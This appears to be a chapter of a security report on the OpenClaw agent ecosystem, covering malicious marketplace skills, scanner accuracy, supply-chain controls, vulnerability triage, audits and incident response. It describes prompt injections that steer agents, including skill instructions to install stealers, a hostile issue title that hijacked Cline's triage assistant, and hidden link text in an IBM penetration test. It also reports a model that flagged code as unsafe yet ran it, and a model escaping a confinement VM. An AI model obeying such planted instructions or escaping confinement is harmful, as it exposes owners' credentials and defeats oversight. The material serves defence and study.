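A text file can be as dangerous as a program. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) compares two malicious skills. One posed as a calculator and included a script that gave an attacker a command line on the user's computer. The other posed as a connection to Google Workspace and didn't need a malicious script, because the "Prerequisites" section of its instructions directed the agent to download and run the attacker's program.

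A virus scanner can detect the calculator's script because attackers had already used nearly identical code in a Python package. The Google Workspace instructions are harder to catch because many legitimate skills also need another program. A model is also more likely to follow such instructions in a skill than the same words in an email, because the runtime presents a skill as something the owner chose. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that delivered malware in two stages without being checked against OpenClaw's rules on shell commands.

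The harmful text can also be outside the skill's folder. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how a security company published a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web address for further instructions. After the skill had passed every marketplace check, the company changed the content at that address.

### ClawHavoc

Attackers began using ClawHub almost as soon as it opened. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills there and on GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

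The campaign's skills were disguised as things people were likely to search for, including cryptocurrency tools (111 skills), YouTube utilities (57) and misspellings of ClawHub's name (29). Their professional-looking documentation included instructions to install a fake prerequisite. On Macs, the prerequisite was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, login keys for other computers, personal files and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On Windows, it was a program that recorded the user's keystrokes.

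The other six skills used different methods. A weather skill sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address. Two skills for betting markets worked as advertised but had a back door hidden among hundreds of lines of working code. Trying either skill would have opened the back door while making the skill seem fine.

Published counts of malicious skills vary a lot:

| Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share | Counted by |
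|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | 2,857 | 12% | Koi, first audit |
| 824 | over 10,700 | under 8% | Koi, by 16 February |
| 76 | 3,984 | 2% | Snyk, cited by Guo and colleagues |
| 1,184 | Not given | Not given | Antiy CERT, cited by Guo and colleagues |

Snyk counted only payloads it had confirmed, which may explain its lower figure. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim that more than 800 malicious skills made up about 20% of the market, but Koi's numbers give less than half that share. All these figures are counts of skills, so they don't show how many people lost anything.

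Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sites. Limiting how many skills an account can publish until it reaches a minimum age would have slowed those accounts considerably. Attackers could open more accounts, but each new one would face the same limit.

### After the clean-up

OpenClaw either removed the skills that Koi reported or marked them as malicious, and it began scanning new skills in February. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the market from February to May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

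Two of the skills, published on 17 May, installed a password stealer on Macs through the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. This failure is more serious than missing a new trick because more than 300 known skills had already followed the same pattern. A third skill contained a file so large that many scanners would skip it. A market can close that gap by refusing any file its scanners can't process. Researchers at another company had exposed the third skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

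The other two skills didn't install malware. One gave financial advice with links that earned its author a commission, and the author could change the recommended products at any time by editing a file on a website. The second had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency for a new token, which the skill's operator bought first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

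Five skills are too few to show how common the problem was. On 31 May, ClawHub's own system labelled 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) malicious. Koi's figure in February was 12%. The share has probably fallen, but the figures aren't fully comparable because Koi's researchers checked each finding, while ClawHub's labels are automatic.

Removing a skill from one marketplace doesn't remove it from the others. After ClawHub took down some skills, Trend Micro found them on other skill sites and in OpenClaw's own GitHub archive. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads.

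ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes fake copies of popular coding-agent skills that install a Windows trojan. On 26 November, 487 public GitHub repositories still contained the malware, and 413 of those were copies of other repositories. The marketplace skills.sh still listed one of the malicious skills, which had passed three security audits.

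### What scanners catch and miss

When OpenClaw introduced scanning in February, ClawHub computed a fingerprint of each skill's files and looked it up in VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the files, ClawHub uploaded them, and a language model read the whole package. ClawHub approved skills judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones from download. It also rescanned every active skill daily, in case a clean one had turned malicious. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", particularly against attacks written in plain language.

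The February scan ran after publication, but OpenClaw says checks have run before publication since June. ClawHub now uses VirusTotal, a search for dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector, an Nvidia tool that looks for hidden instructions and excessive access, partly by using a language model. An AI reviewer called ClawScan gives the final verdict based on the results and the publisher's history. ClawHub added Tencent's scanner later in the year.

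*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen et al.) compared the three original scanners on the 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but in 81.9% of those cases only one did. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the skills, so blocking everything it flagged would have made ClawHub far less useful.

Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw's foundation and Nvidia, attribute the disagreement to differences in what the tools inspect. They point out that VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. That comparison is misleading because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of those skills and flagged all 14 for which it had one. VirusTotal's 73% also does not measure accuracy, since its results helped to determine the verdict. The explanation is still plausible, but testing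 it would require people to label a sample of skills by hand, which the team has proposed.

ClawScan flagged 37.8% of the skills as suspicious. Warnings on so many skills don't help users much, and users will probably learn to ignore them. One of the flagged skills, a controller for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. The warning had some basis, because the skill could take commands through channels its description didn't properly disclose, but the skill wasn't malware.

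False alarms also take up moderators' time. In roughly April 2026, before ClawScan took its current form, moderators closed more than 700 cases on ClawHub. OpenClaw reported that about 460 of these, nearly two-thirds, were appeals for a rescan from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because OpenClaw didn't publish the total number of flagged skills or the number of authors who didn't appeal.

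Scanners also miss malicious skills. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the company's malicious test skills got past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills to measure both missed attacks and false alarms. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves, keeping only those that did something harmful when a real agent ran them in a sandbox. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks in code but far fewer of those in instructions. Tools from other fields also did badly, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

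VirusTotal's detection rate differed by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills it was tested on. It was among the best tools on skills collected from real marketplaces but among the worst on the wider set. Most of the marketplace skills came from one campaign, ClawHavoc, so a scanner's success on them is weak evidence of how well it will detect skills from other attackers.

Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms when few skills are malicious. Wrongly flagging 1% of ClawHub's skills would mean about 670 false alarms, more than three times the number of skills labelled malicious in May. Automatic blocking therefore makes sense for known malware, but a person should review less certain cases. ClawHub could review the most widely used of these first.

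OpenClaw has released ClawScan as a tool that anyone can run with ClawHub's settings. Attackers can use it to check whether their skills pass before uploading them, but they could already find out by submitting skills under throwaway accounts. Researchers gain more from the release, since they previously couldn't reproduce ClawHub's verdicts.

### Five other controls

| Control | Works against | Fails when | Drawback |
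|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Throwaway accounts, imitations of official names | An attacker steals a real publisher's account | New authors wait longer to publish |
| Declared permissions | Access the task doesn't need | The runtime doesn't enforce them | Authors must list what each skill uses |
| Signing | Changes made after the author signed | The author is malicious or loses the key | Authors must manage keys |
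| Version pinning | Malicious updates | The chosen version is already malicious, or fetches instructions from the web | Fixes don't arrive automatically |
| Delayed installation | Attacks that others discover quickly | Nobody discovers the attack in time | Fixes and new features arrive late |

ClawHub initially did little to verify publishers. In June, Manifold Security found 23 outside add-ons whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/", according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief. There was no evidence of malicious code in the add-ons, and ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed the add-ons within two days. But verified names don't protect users if someone steals a publisher's account. In the November campaign, attackers used a stolen GitHub token to put malware in 20 genuine developers' repositories.

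A signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The November malware included a validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded the attacker's code from another file in the same folder. A marketplace should therefore sign the whole package rather than single files. At the end of May, ClawHub had proposed signing skills but had not yet done so.

Version pinning means staying on one version until the owner decides to change it. It would have protected people who installed the cloned skills before the attackers added malicious code. It wouldn't have protected against the skill Hoppe describes, because the files on the user's computer never changed. A marketplace could require authors to include all instructions in the package, but many useful skills need to read current information from the web, and a model may treat that information as instructions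 too.

Waiting a week before installing anything new would probably have protected most users from the first wave of ClawHavoc, which researchers exposed within days. It wouldn't have protected them from the skill with the oversized file, which people could still download two months after it was exposed. Waiting also works only if someone else installs or examines the skill first.

Declared permissions could offer the most protection, because they can limit a malicious skill that everyone has missed. Every ClawHub skill now has a *Skill Card*, which lists its publisher, abilities and scan results. ClawHub verifies the contents instead of copying the author's description. But the card only informs the user. To enforce the listed abilities, the runtime would have to block the agent's other tools while the agent followed the skill, so that a skill for handling receipts, for example, could search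 mail but not open a shell. This is difficult when one task uses several skills, or when a skill's instructions remain in the conversation afterwards. Permissions are easier to enforce for plugins and other add-ons that contain code, because each tool can run in WebAssembly with no initial permissions, as in IronClaw.

Until OpenClaw enforces such limits, owners can pin versions, wait before installing and avoid skills they don't need. An owner looking for receipts, for example, could ask the agent to search for them without a skill.

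### Flaws in dependencies

A *dependency* is outside code that a program needs in order to run. An agent's dependencies might include libraries for reading PDF files or fetching web pages. Their developers usually don't know that an agent is using them.

In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent runs into a known flaw in open-source code. They took 52 flaws from 49 projects, set up the conditions each flaw required, and had an agent complete a full task. In 51 cases the flaw had a security effect. In 32 of these, the effect reached the text the model reads. In another 15, it appeared in a tool's output but didn't reach the model, often because the runtime had removed the sensitive text. The remaining four affected only the underlying software or files.

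A flaw in a file-reading tool might let it open files outside the one folder it should read. An ordinary program with this flaw might display the wrong file, but an agent adds the file's contents to its prompt and could then include them in a message to someone else.

The team deliberately triggered every flaw, so the 51 out of 52 figure doesn't measure how likely a flawed dependency is to cause harm. A list of vulnerable dependencies doesn't show that likelihood either. The team's tool, OSCAR, runs the same task with the vulnerable and repaired versions of a dependency and compares the results. In a separate test, it correctly determined whether a flaw had an effect in 96% of cases. Maintainers could use such comparisons to decide which updates are urgent, but an effect that never reaches the model, such as a deleted file, can still be serious.

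The simplest protection is to have fewer dependencies. The OpenClaw project says it reduced its dependencies between February and May, partly by moving functions into plugins. A project can pin exact versions of the dependencies it keeps and wait a few days before adopting new versions, except for security fixes.

### Who can publish a release

A malicious release is worse than a malicious skill because it reaches people who did nothing except update. Steinberger alone decided when to publish OpenClaw's early releases. Now he and one other foundation employee handle releases through scripts, with required checks and a sign-off.

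Two people approving a release are more likely to notice a mistake than one, and an attacker who takes over one person's account still needs the other's approval. These benefits depend on there being no other way to publish. Anyone who steals a stored password or token that can publish on its own can bypass the approval.

This happened to Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to 21 December 2025, when the project set up an AI assistant to sort issues, the problem reports posted on its GitHub page. The assistant used Anthropic's Claude and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could try to hijack it by opening an issue that contained a prompt injection.

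The assistant's job could read the project's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. However, it shared a *cache* with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. A cache stores files that automated jobs reuse to save time. An attacker who controlled the assistant could plant files in the cache, and the release job would later run them with access to the publishing tokens.

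Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't respond until Khan published the flaw on 9 February, then removed the assistant within half an hour. The team also tried to cancel the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. The npm management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had cancelled the exposed one.

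On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline replaced it after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads, though some may have been made by automated systems or by the same person more than once.

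The damage was small because OpenClaw isn't malware, but the attacker could have used the same token to deliver a password stealer. Cline compared every release from the period of exposure with its source code and found no other unauthorised releases.

Cline then stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Its release job now authenticates to npm each time and gets a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal. Each version also has *build provenance*, a signed record of the source code and the automated job that produced it. A version published with a stolen token would lack this record, and software that checks for the record could refuse to install that version.

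Provenance wouldn't necessarily reveal an attack through the cache, because planted files could change the program during a genuine release job. The record would then correctly name the job and the source code, even though the program was malicious. Cline therefore also stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. Someone can detect this kind of tampering by rebuilding the program on a separate machine and comparing the results.

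Cline removed its issue-sorting assistant and says any replacement will be read-only and have no shell. A busier project may not want to give up its assistant. OpenClaw uses ClawSweeper to sort issues and proposed code changes because maintainers can't keep up by hand. Such an assistant can still suggest labels and spot duplicates if it runs in a separate account that shares no cache, token or machine with the release process. A person or a simple program can then apply the labels, so that a hostile issue title can at worst cause an issue to be mislabeled.

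## Handling vulnerability reports, audits and updates

Adnan Khan privately warned Cline about its issue-sorting assistant more than five weeks before the project responded. OpenClaw's maintainers, by contrast, received so many warnings that they struggled to pick out the real ones.

### From report to disclosure

In March 2026 a researcher reported that OpenClaw's */allowlist* command didn't check for administrator rights, so a caller without them could permanently change a list of permitted senders. The researcher had confirmed the flaw in version 2026.3.23 the day after its release. The report, which GitLab reproduces in its advisory database, gives the exact lines of code and explains why the flaw was within the project's scope and why three similar advisories didn't already cover it.

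OpenClaw asks people to report vulnerabilities privately, through GitHub or by email, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before there is a fix. Under OpenClaw's *Incident response*, a maintainer then confirms which component and versions the flaw affects and which trust boundary it crosses, and decides whether it is a security issue or only a possible improvement. The project reserves the "critical" rating for a compromised release, a flaw that attackers are already using, or a flaw that lets an attacker cross a trust boundary without logging in and gain major control or data. A flaw that lets a logged-in caller do something serious without permission is normally rated "high".

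Maintainers then reproduce the flaw on supported releases and on the newest code. They write a fix and a *regression test*, an automated test that fails if the flaw returns. They release fixes for critical and high-severity flaws as soon as they can and include other fixes in the next regular release. They then publish the advisory, request a CVE number where appropriate, and review why nobody caught the flaw earlier. The process has no deadlines, so a researcher who hears nothing for a month can't tell whether that is normal.

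A repair can also miss part of the problem. In *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*, a Hacker News thread started by kykeonaut, Steinberger described an incomplete fix to device pairing. Maintainers had changed the gateway to pass a caller's permissions to the function that approves new devices. But the command */pair approve* called the same function without them, and the function skipped its check when permissions were missing. Someone with limited access could therefore approve a device with administrator rights.

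A regression test of the gateway's route would have passed because that route was fixed. After repairing a function, maintainers need to look for everything else that calls it. A function that grants access should also fail closed.

### Twelve reports a day

By OpenClaw's figures, the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or almost 12 a day. If a maintainer needs half an hour to read a report, test it and reply, that is about six hours of work every day. Half an hour is only a guess, and a difficult report could take days.

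Maintainers published 535 of the reports as advisories and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 with no stated outcome. Reviewing the invalid reports alone would have taken more than nine working weeks at half an hour each.

The project's maintainers decide which reports are "invalid", and their decisions depend on its trust model. An outside researcher could check these decisions by reviewing a random sample of closed reports. Reviewing fifty would take about 25 hours and would show how often maintainers had rejected a real flaw.

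Maintainers closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical (87%), compared with 651 of the other 1,200 (54%). Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to critical, the more likely it is to be nonsense. That may be true, but relabelling could explain part of the difference. SkillsMP's *Security Triage*, a set of instructions for an AI assistant copied from a fork of OpenClaw, tells the assistant to keep a report open if the flaw is real and only its severity is wrong. When maintainers accept an exaggerated report and lower its rating, it is no longer counted as critical, while a rejected report can keep its original label. If they had downgraded 50 accepted reports this way, the share of invalid reports among those submitted as critical would be 60% (95 of 159).

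Researchers' totals are lower than 1,309 because they left out rejected reports:

| Up to | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 470 | Advisories since 31 January | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 30 April | 535 | Reports since 10 January that became published advisories | OpenClaw |
| 15 May | 602 | Published advisories since 31 January | Zhang and colleagues |
| 23 September | 629 | Advisories that GitHub had reviewed | *Agents on the Patch Path* |

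The first three totals are consistent with one another, rising by 65 advisories in the second half of April and 67 in the first half of May. The last total, four months later, is only 27 higher. New reports had probably slowed, as Steinberger said, but this total covers only advisories that GitHub had reviewed, so the size of the slowdown is unclear. Databases also sometimes list a flaw twice. For example, GitLab (2026) still shows a withdrawn duplicate of an advisory about reactions to Signal messages.

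### Sorting reports without losing real ones

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* requires eight items in a report and gives low priority to any report without steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence of its impact and advice on fixing it. To get the fastest decision, a researcher must also explain why the project's list of excluded findings doesn't apply.

The working reproduction is the most useful of these requirements. A language model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, but a maintainer can run a reproduction and see whether it works. Even a working reproduction doesn't prove that the flaw crosses a trust boundary. The requirement for repair advice is harder to defend, because a person who discovers that strangers can command their agent may have no idea how to fix the code. Steinberger has written that a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" is better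 than a well-formatted one without substance, and the policy would be better if it included that preference.

Software can help sort vulnerability reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which the security company's engineers use OpenAI's models to find and repair flaws in open-source projects. Trail of Bits found that duplicates are the easiest problem, because even simple AI tools can match a new report to an open one about the same lines of code. False alarms and exaggerated severity are harder, and models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical. When guided by the security documentation of PyCA, a group that maintains cryptography software for Python, models raised far fewer false alarms.

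A written threat model also helps before a report arrives, because researchers can give it to their own AI tools. A maintainer in the programme said that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but almost always wrong about the project's security model.

Under the instructions on SkillsMP, an assistant may recommend closing a report only if it is a duplicate, is wrong about how the released program behaves, is out of scope, or describes a flaw that maintainers fixed before any release contained it. A fix in the newest code isn't enough to close a report if the latest release still has the flaw, because most people run a release. The assistant drafts a reply with the evidence, and a maintainer posts it.

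The assistant's instruction to prefer repairs that preserve users' habits over stricter defaults, unless a trust boundary requires otherwise, is more questionable. It avoids needless disruption but also favours the loose defaults that make many attacks possible. An assistant that reads strangers' reports, like Cline's issue-sorting assistant, also must not have access to publishing credentials.

### Credit, staff and money

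OpenClaw has no budget to pay for vulnerability reports. Payment can also attract bad reports. The project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying for reports in January 2026 after receiving many that sounded plausible but described nothing exploitable. Steinberger wants researchers to get more credit for finding and fixing a flaw than for filing an alarming report. This costs the project no money and favours people who understand the code, but maintainers still have to review the fix.

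A project can also recruit people who send good reports, since they can judge later ones. Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, received credit for nine of the first 73 advisories. The security policy lists Jamieson O'Reilly, who had publicly exposed badly configured installations, as the person responsible for security and trust.

Much of the other help has come from companies. According to OpenClaw, Nvidia lent engineers, Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, and OpenAI provided its models and a tool for finding flaws. Microsoft and GitHub helped through the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund. The project hasn't given amounts for any of this. Tencent's security team also has a direct channel for exchanging vulnerability information with the project. This could get fixes into Tencent's own version of OpenClaw sooner than into small forks, which wait for the public advisory.

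Few new projects will attract sponsors like these. The Trail of Bits and OpenAI programme offers selected projects a week of an engineer's time. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers check every finding before it reaches a maintainer. That check is more useful to a small team than another automated scanner, because the team can already get more warnings than it has time to read.

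### Rules written for agents

Maintainers can also look for flaws before outsiders report them. Static analysis tools search source code for dangerous patterns without running it. Semgrep compares code with templates. CodeQL turns a program into a database that developers can query, so it can often detect a safety check in a separate function.

Zhang and colleagues found that both tools missed most of OpenClaw's known flaws, because their standard rules target ordinary web applications. The team wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for code found in agents, such as prompt builders and skill loaders. It based them on 229 advisories published before April 2026 and tested them once on 217 later ones. *Recall* is the share of known flaws that a tool detects:

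| Type of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep | With new rules | CodeQL | With new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, later advisories only | 217 | 21.7% | 66.8% | 13.8% | 75.1% |
| Following a link out of a permitted folder | 15 | 0% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | 23.4% | 58.4% | 9.1% | 80.5% |
| Incomplete list of forbidden items | 16 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

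The last three rows include the advisories that the team used to write the rules. Incomplete lists remain hard to catch because a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one. To detect the gap, a tool would need a specification of what the list was meant to block.

The scoring was generous because a flaw counted as detected if the tool raised any warning in a file that the repair later changed, even if the warning was about something else. On OpenClaw's full code in June, CodeQL's standard queries raised 216 warnings, although 21 of the 104 queries didn't finish within four hours. With the new queries, it raised 3,756. A tool that raises so many more warnings will sometimes flag the right file by chance, so part of the improvement in recall may not be real.

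The team then checked 25 warnings from each tool on the current code, and only three per tool (12%) were correct. The overall rate may be lower, because the team spread its sample across the rules, and none of the sampled warnings from the rules that raise the most warnings were correct. At ten minutes each, checking all 3,473 of Semgrep's warnings would take almost 580 hours.

All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, such as one that looks for a sandbox turned off by default. OpenClaw already runs Semgrep and CodeQL on proposed changes, so it could add the narrow rules with little extra work and run the broad ones only in occasional audits.

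### AI systems and expert auditors

AISLE, a company that builds an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported 15 of the first 73 published OpenClaw flaws, more than anyone else. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* lists one as critical, nine as high severity and five as moderate. Most of them let someone bypass a check on who could reach the agent or what it could run.

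The critical flaw was in OpenClaw's add-on for phone calls. The add-on checked whether the end of a caller's number matched the end of a permitted number, but it treated a missing number as blank text, which matches the end of any number. An anonymous caller could therefore speak to the agent and use its tools. A test with a withheld number would have revealed the flaw, but a developer who tests with real phones might not think to try one.

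Fort is AISLE's chief scientist, and the article promotes the company. It doesn't report the number of false alarms or how much work people did, although the advisories credit three researchers. The 21% share covers only the first wave, when few others had examined the code. Still, the flaws are public and maintainers accepted them, so the system found real problems quickly.

Similar results have since become common. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found these issues across 25 projects, including protections that had been silently disabled.

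Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw with AI assistance, and its experts reviewed the findings. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. By September, the project had released fixes for everything it could act on. About 8% of the flaws were rated high or critical, compared with a third of the earlier advisories that Zhang and colleagues analysed. The lower share is encouraging, though different people rated the two sets.

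Three kinds of mistake kept recurring:

- *Permissions got lost between steps.* One part of the program knew what a caller could do but didn't pass that on to the next part. The faulty */pair approve* command is an earlier example.
- *One thing had several internal names.* Suppose a rule blocks access to a conversation under its full identifier, but the program also accepts a short name. A caller who uses the short name may get past the rule.
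- *The program checked one thing and used another.* The file races that Cyera reported worked this way.

All three become more likely when a request passes through many components. A good fix is to convert each name to a single permanent identifier at the start, carry the caller's permissions with the request, and check those permissions again immediately before the action.

The auditors also concluded that a running task must lose access as soon as the operator revokes it. An ordinary web request lasts less than a second, so checking access once at the start is usually enough. But an agent may work for hours. With only that first check, a task that a contractor started at eleven could keep reading files all afternoon, even if the operator removed the contractor at noon.

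OpenClaw had already made related mistakes with logins. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) records that replacing a device's token didn't close connections that were already open. In GitLab's *GHSA-xmxx-7p24-h892* (2026), a gateway could keep accepting an old token until someone restarted it. In either case, an owner who replaced a stolen token might have wrongly believed the thief was locked out.

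Repeated checks slow the agent slightly and can leave a task half done. They are worth these drawbacks before the agent sends a message, changes a file or uses a password, but not before every line of output.

Audits also go out of date. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2* release lists 784 pull requests, any of which could reintroduce one of the three mistakes. Writing a regression test for each finding would preserve more of the audit's value than repeating the audit once a year.

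Fixing security issues now takes more effort than finding them. In November, Trail of Bits listed 2,055 issues across 72 codebases in its programme. Its engineers had written fixes for 679 (33%), and maintainers had accepted fixes for 472 (23%). A project that can get only one kind of help should ask for people who will write and test fixes.

### Testing agents in place

A penetration test examines a working installation by attacking it. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out in 2025 on closed-source agents. These products had gone through formal reviews, so the tests help show whether OpenClaw's problems came only from amateur habits.

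One product was an assistant that analysed bug reports on GitHub when a developer added a tag. The testers hid instructions inside an empty link, which the developer couldn't see on the page but the model could read. They could practise on their own repositories first, and the assistant's detailed replies helped them improve failed attempts. The assistant was allowed to run two common programs that can start other programs. The assistant's developers had blocked one option that does this but missed another. The testers used the missed option to get a command line inside the assistant's container, which could reach stored copies of other customers' code.

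The other product let customers build their own agents. Its model identified a request for dangerous code as unsafe but still wrote and ran the code. A debugging page let customers run code without using the model. The container could connect to any internet address, and some files remained in it between sessions.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the teams what protections they had relied on. The GitHub team trusted its command filter and believed that a developer who added the tag had consented to everything the assistant did. The developers assumed that existing cloud security would catch an intruder, but the monitoring system ignored the attack because it came from a trusted internal service.

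A search of the source code might have found the faulty command filter. It would probably have missed the container's access to other customers' data and the silent monitoring system, because both depended on how the company had set up its servers. A small project can run a modest version of such a test by installing its agent as a new user would, planting a harmless fake password, and trying to get the agent to send it out.

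Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's February code. They praised its many allowlists but found that rules for the whole program, an agent, a session and a tool could override one another in complicated ways. An operator may write a valid rule that doesn't do what they meant, and a settings audit can't detect this without a record of what they intended. A command that shows which rule takes precedence for a given action would help.

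### Getting fixes to users

Operators still have to install the fixes, and many apparently had not when SecurityScorecard estimated that 15,200 exposed installations had a known flaw. Fort cites a much higher figure, that 93% of 42,000 exposed installations were vulnerable because of default settings. That is hard to reconcile with Censys' observation that most control pages required a token. OpenClaw could provide better evidence by publishing how many update requests come from each version, without recording who sent them.

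People have understandable reasons to delay updating. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, advised users to back up before updating because the release moved their conversation records into a new database. Someone who wants one security fix may also have to accept hundreds of other changes. Any of these could break an automation or loosen a default setting, as the September change to session access did.

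OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* introduced a partial solution. LTS stands for long-term support, which means continuing to fix an old version without adding features to it. OpenClaw now issues an "extended-stable" version each month and adds security and reliability fixes to it from newer releases. The first, 2026.6.33, was based on version 2026.6.11. OpenClaw supports each extended-stable version for at least a month, but only until the next one appears.

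OpenClaw doesn't yet call this channel long-term support, and a month is short for a company that needs several weeks to test an upgrade. The channel is still the better choice for most people who depend on their agent. Operators should select it as their update channel, because installing the version once doesn't keep them on the channel.

Installing updates automatically would help people who never check for them, but it would also deliver a malicious release faster. A sensible compromise is to install security fixes from the stable channel automatically once they pass the release checks, and to let users delay new features.

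Delaying installing a security fix is risky because attackers read published fixes too. OpenClaw version 2026.3.31 fixed the flaw that left old connections open, and the advisory followed on 3 April, so users had about three days to update before the flaw was publicly described. Attackers who watch the code don't have to wait for the advisory. Trail of Bits took a day to build a system that reads old vulnerability records and searches other code for similar flaws. Attackers with comparable models could probably do the same with OpenClaw's fixes, so monthly updates are too slow for a serious flaw in anything strangers can reach.

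Companies that include OpenClaw in their own software may learn about its vulnerabilities late, because GitHub's automatic alerts depend on its review of each advisory. *Agents on the Patch Path* found that recent advisories waited about 19 to 22 days on average for that review. GitHub's workload is also growing. It had reviewed 10,492 advisories for all software in 2026 by 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. These companies should therefore follow OpenClaw's advisories directly.

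Even a fully updated system can have flaws that nobody has reported. Trail of Bits asked the model GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine built to confine agents, and it succeeded three times. In the last escape, it found and combined three unknown flaws. Owners should still limit which accounts an agent can use, even when the software is up to date.

### After a compromise

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells an owner who suspects an intrusion to act in this order:

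1. *Contain it.* Stop the gateway, restrict it to the local machine, and turn off messages from strangers.
2. *Replace credentials.* Change the gateway's token or password, the secrets on other computers that connect to it, and the keys for messaging services and model providers.
3. *Investigate.* Read the logs and conversation records, look for settings that widened access, and run the deep security audit.
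4. *Collect evidence.* Record the time, the version, what the attacker sent, what the agent did and whether outsiders could reach the gateway.

The owner should copy the logs before restarting the computer. By default, OpenClaw stores them in a temporary folder that many systems empty on restart. The owner should also restart the gateway after changing its token, because some changes take effect only then.

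These steps are enough if an attacker only sent messages to the agent, but not if the attacker ran commands outside a sandbox, since a hidden program could read the new passwords as the owner types them. In that case, the owner should disconnect the computer, change the passwords from another device, and reinstall the operating system. Reinstalling erases evidence unless the owner copies the disk first, but most people at home will reasonably care more about regaining control.

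### Duties under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It took effect in December 2024, but most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. The Act places lighter duties on *open-source software stewards*, organisations that aren't the manufacturer but give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit this description, as long as it doesn't begin selling the software itself.

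Article 24 requires a steward to have a documented security policy that covers secure development and vulnerability handling, and to cooperate with the authorities. OpenClaw's published policy and response process already cover much of this.

Stewards will also have to report flaws that attackers are actively using, to the extent that they help develop the software. The Act requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of such a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers have had to do this since 11 September 2026. Article 24 extends the duty to stewards but applies only from December 2027, so on a plain reading the foundation has another year before it must comply.

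Stewards can't be fined under the Act, but manufacturers can. From December 2027, a company that sells a product built on OpenClaw in the EU must check the open-source parts it uses, report any flaws it finds in them to their maintainers, and share any fix it writes. This could bring OpenClaw more ready-made fixes, but also more reports. The 24-hour warning will be the hardest duty for a team of mostly volunteers, because someone must always be available to recognise a real attack.
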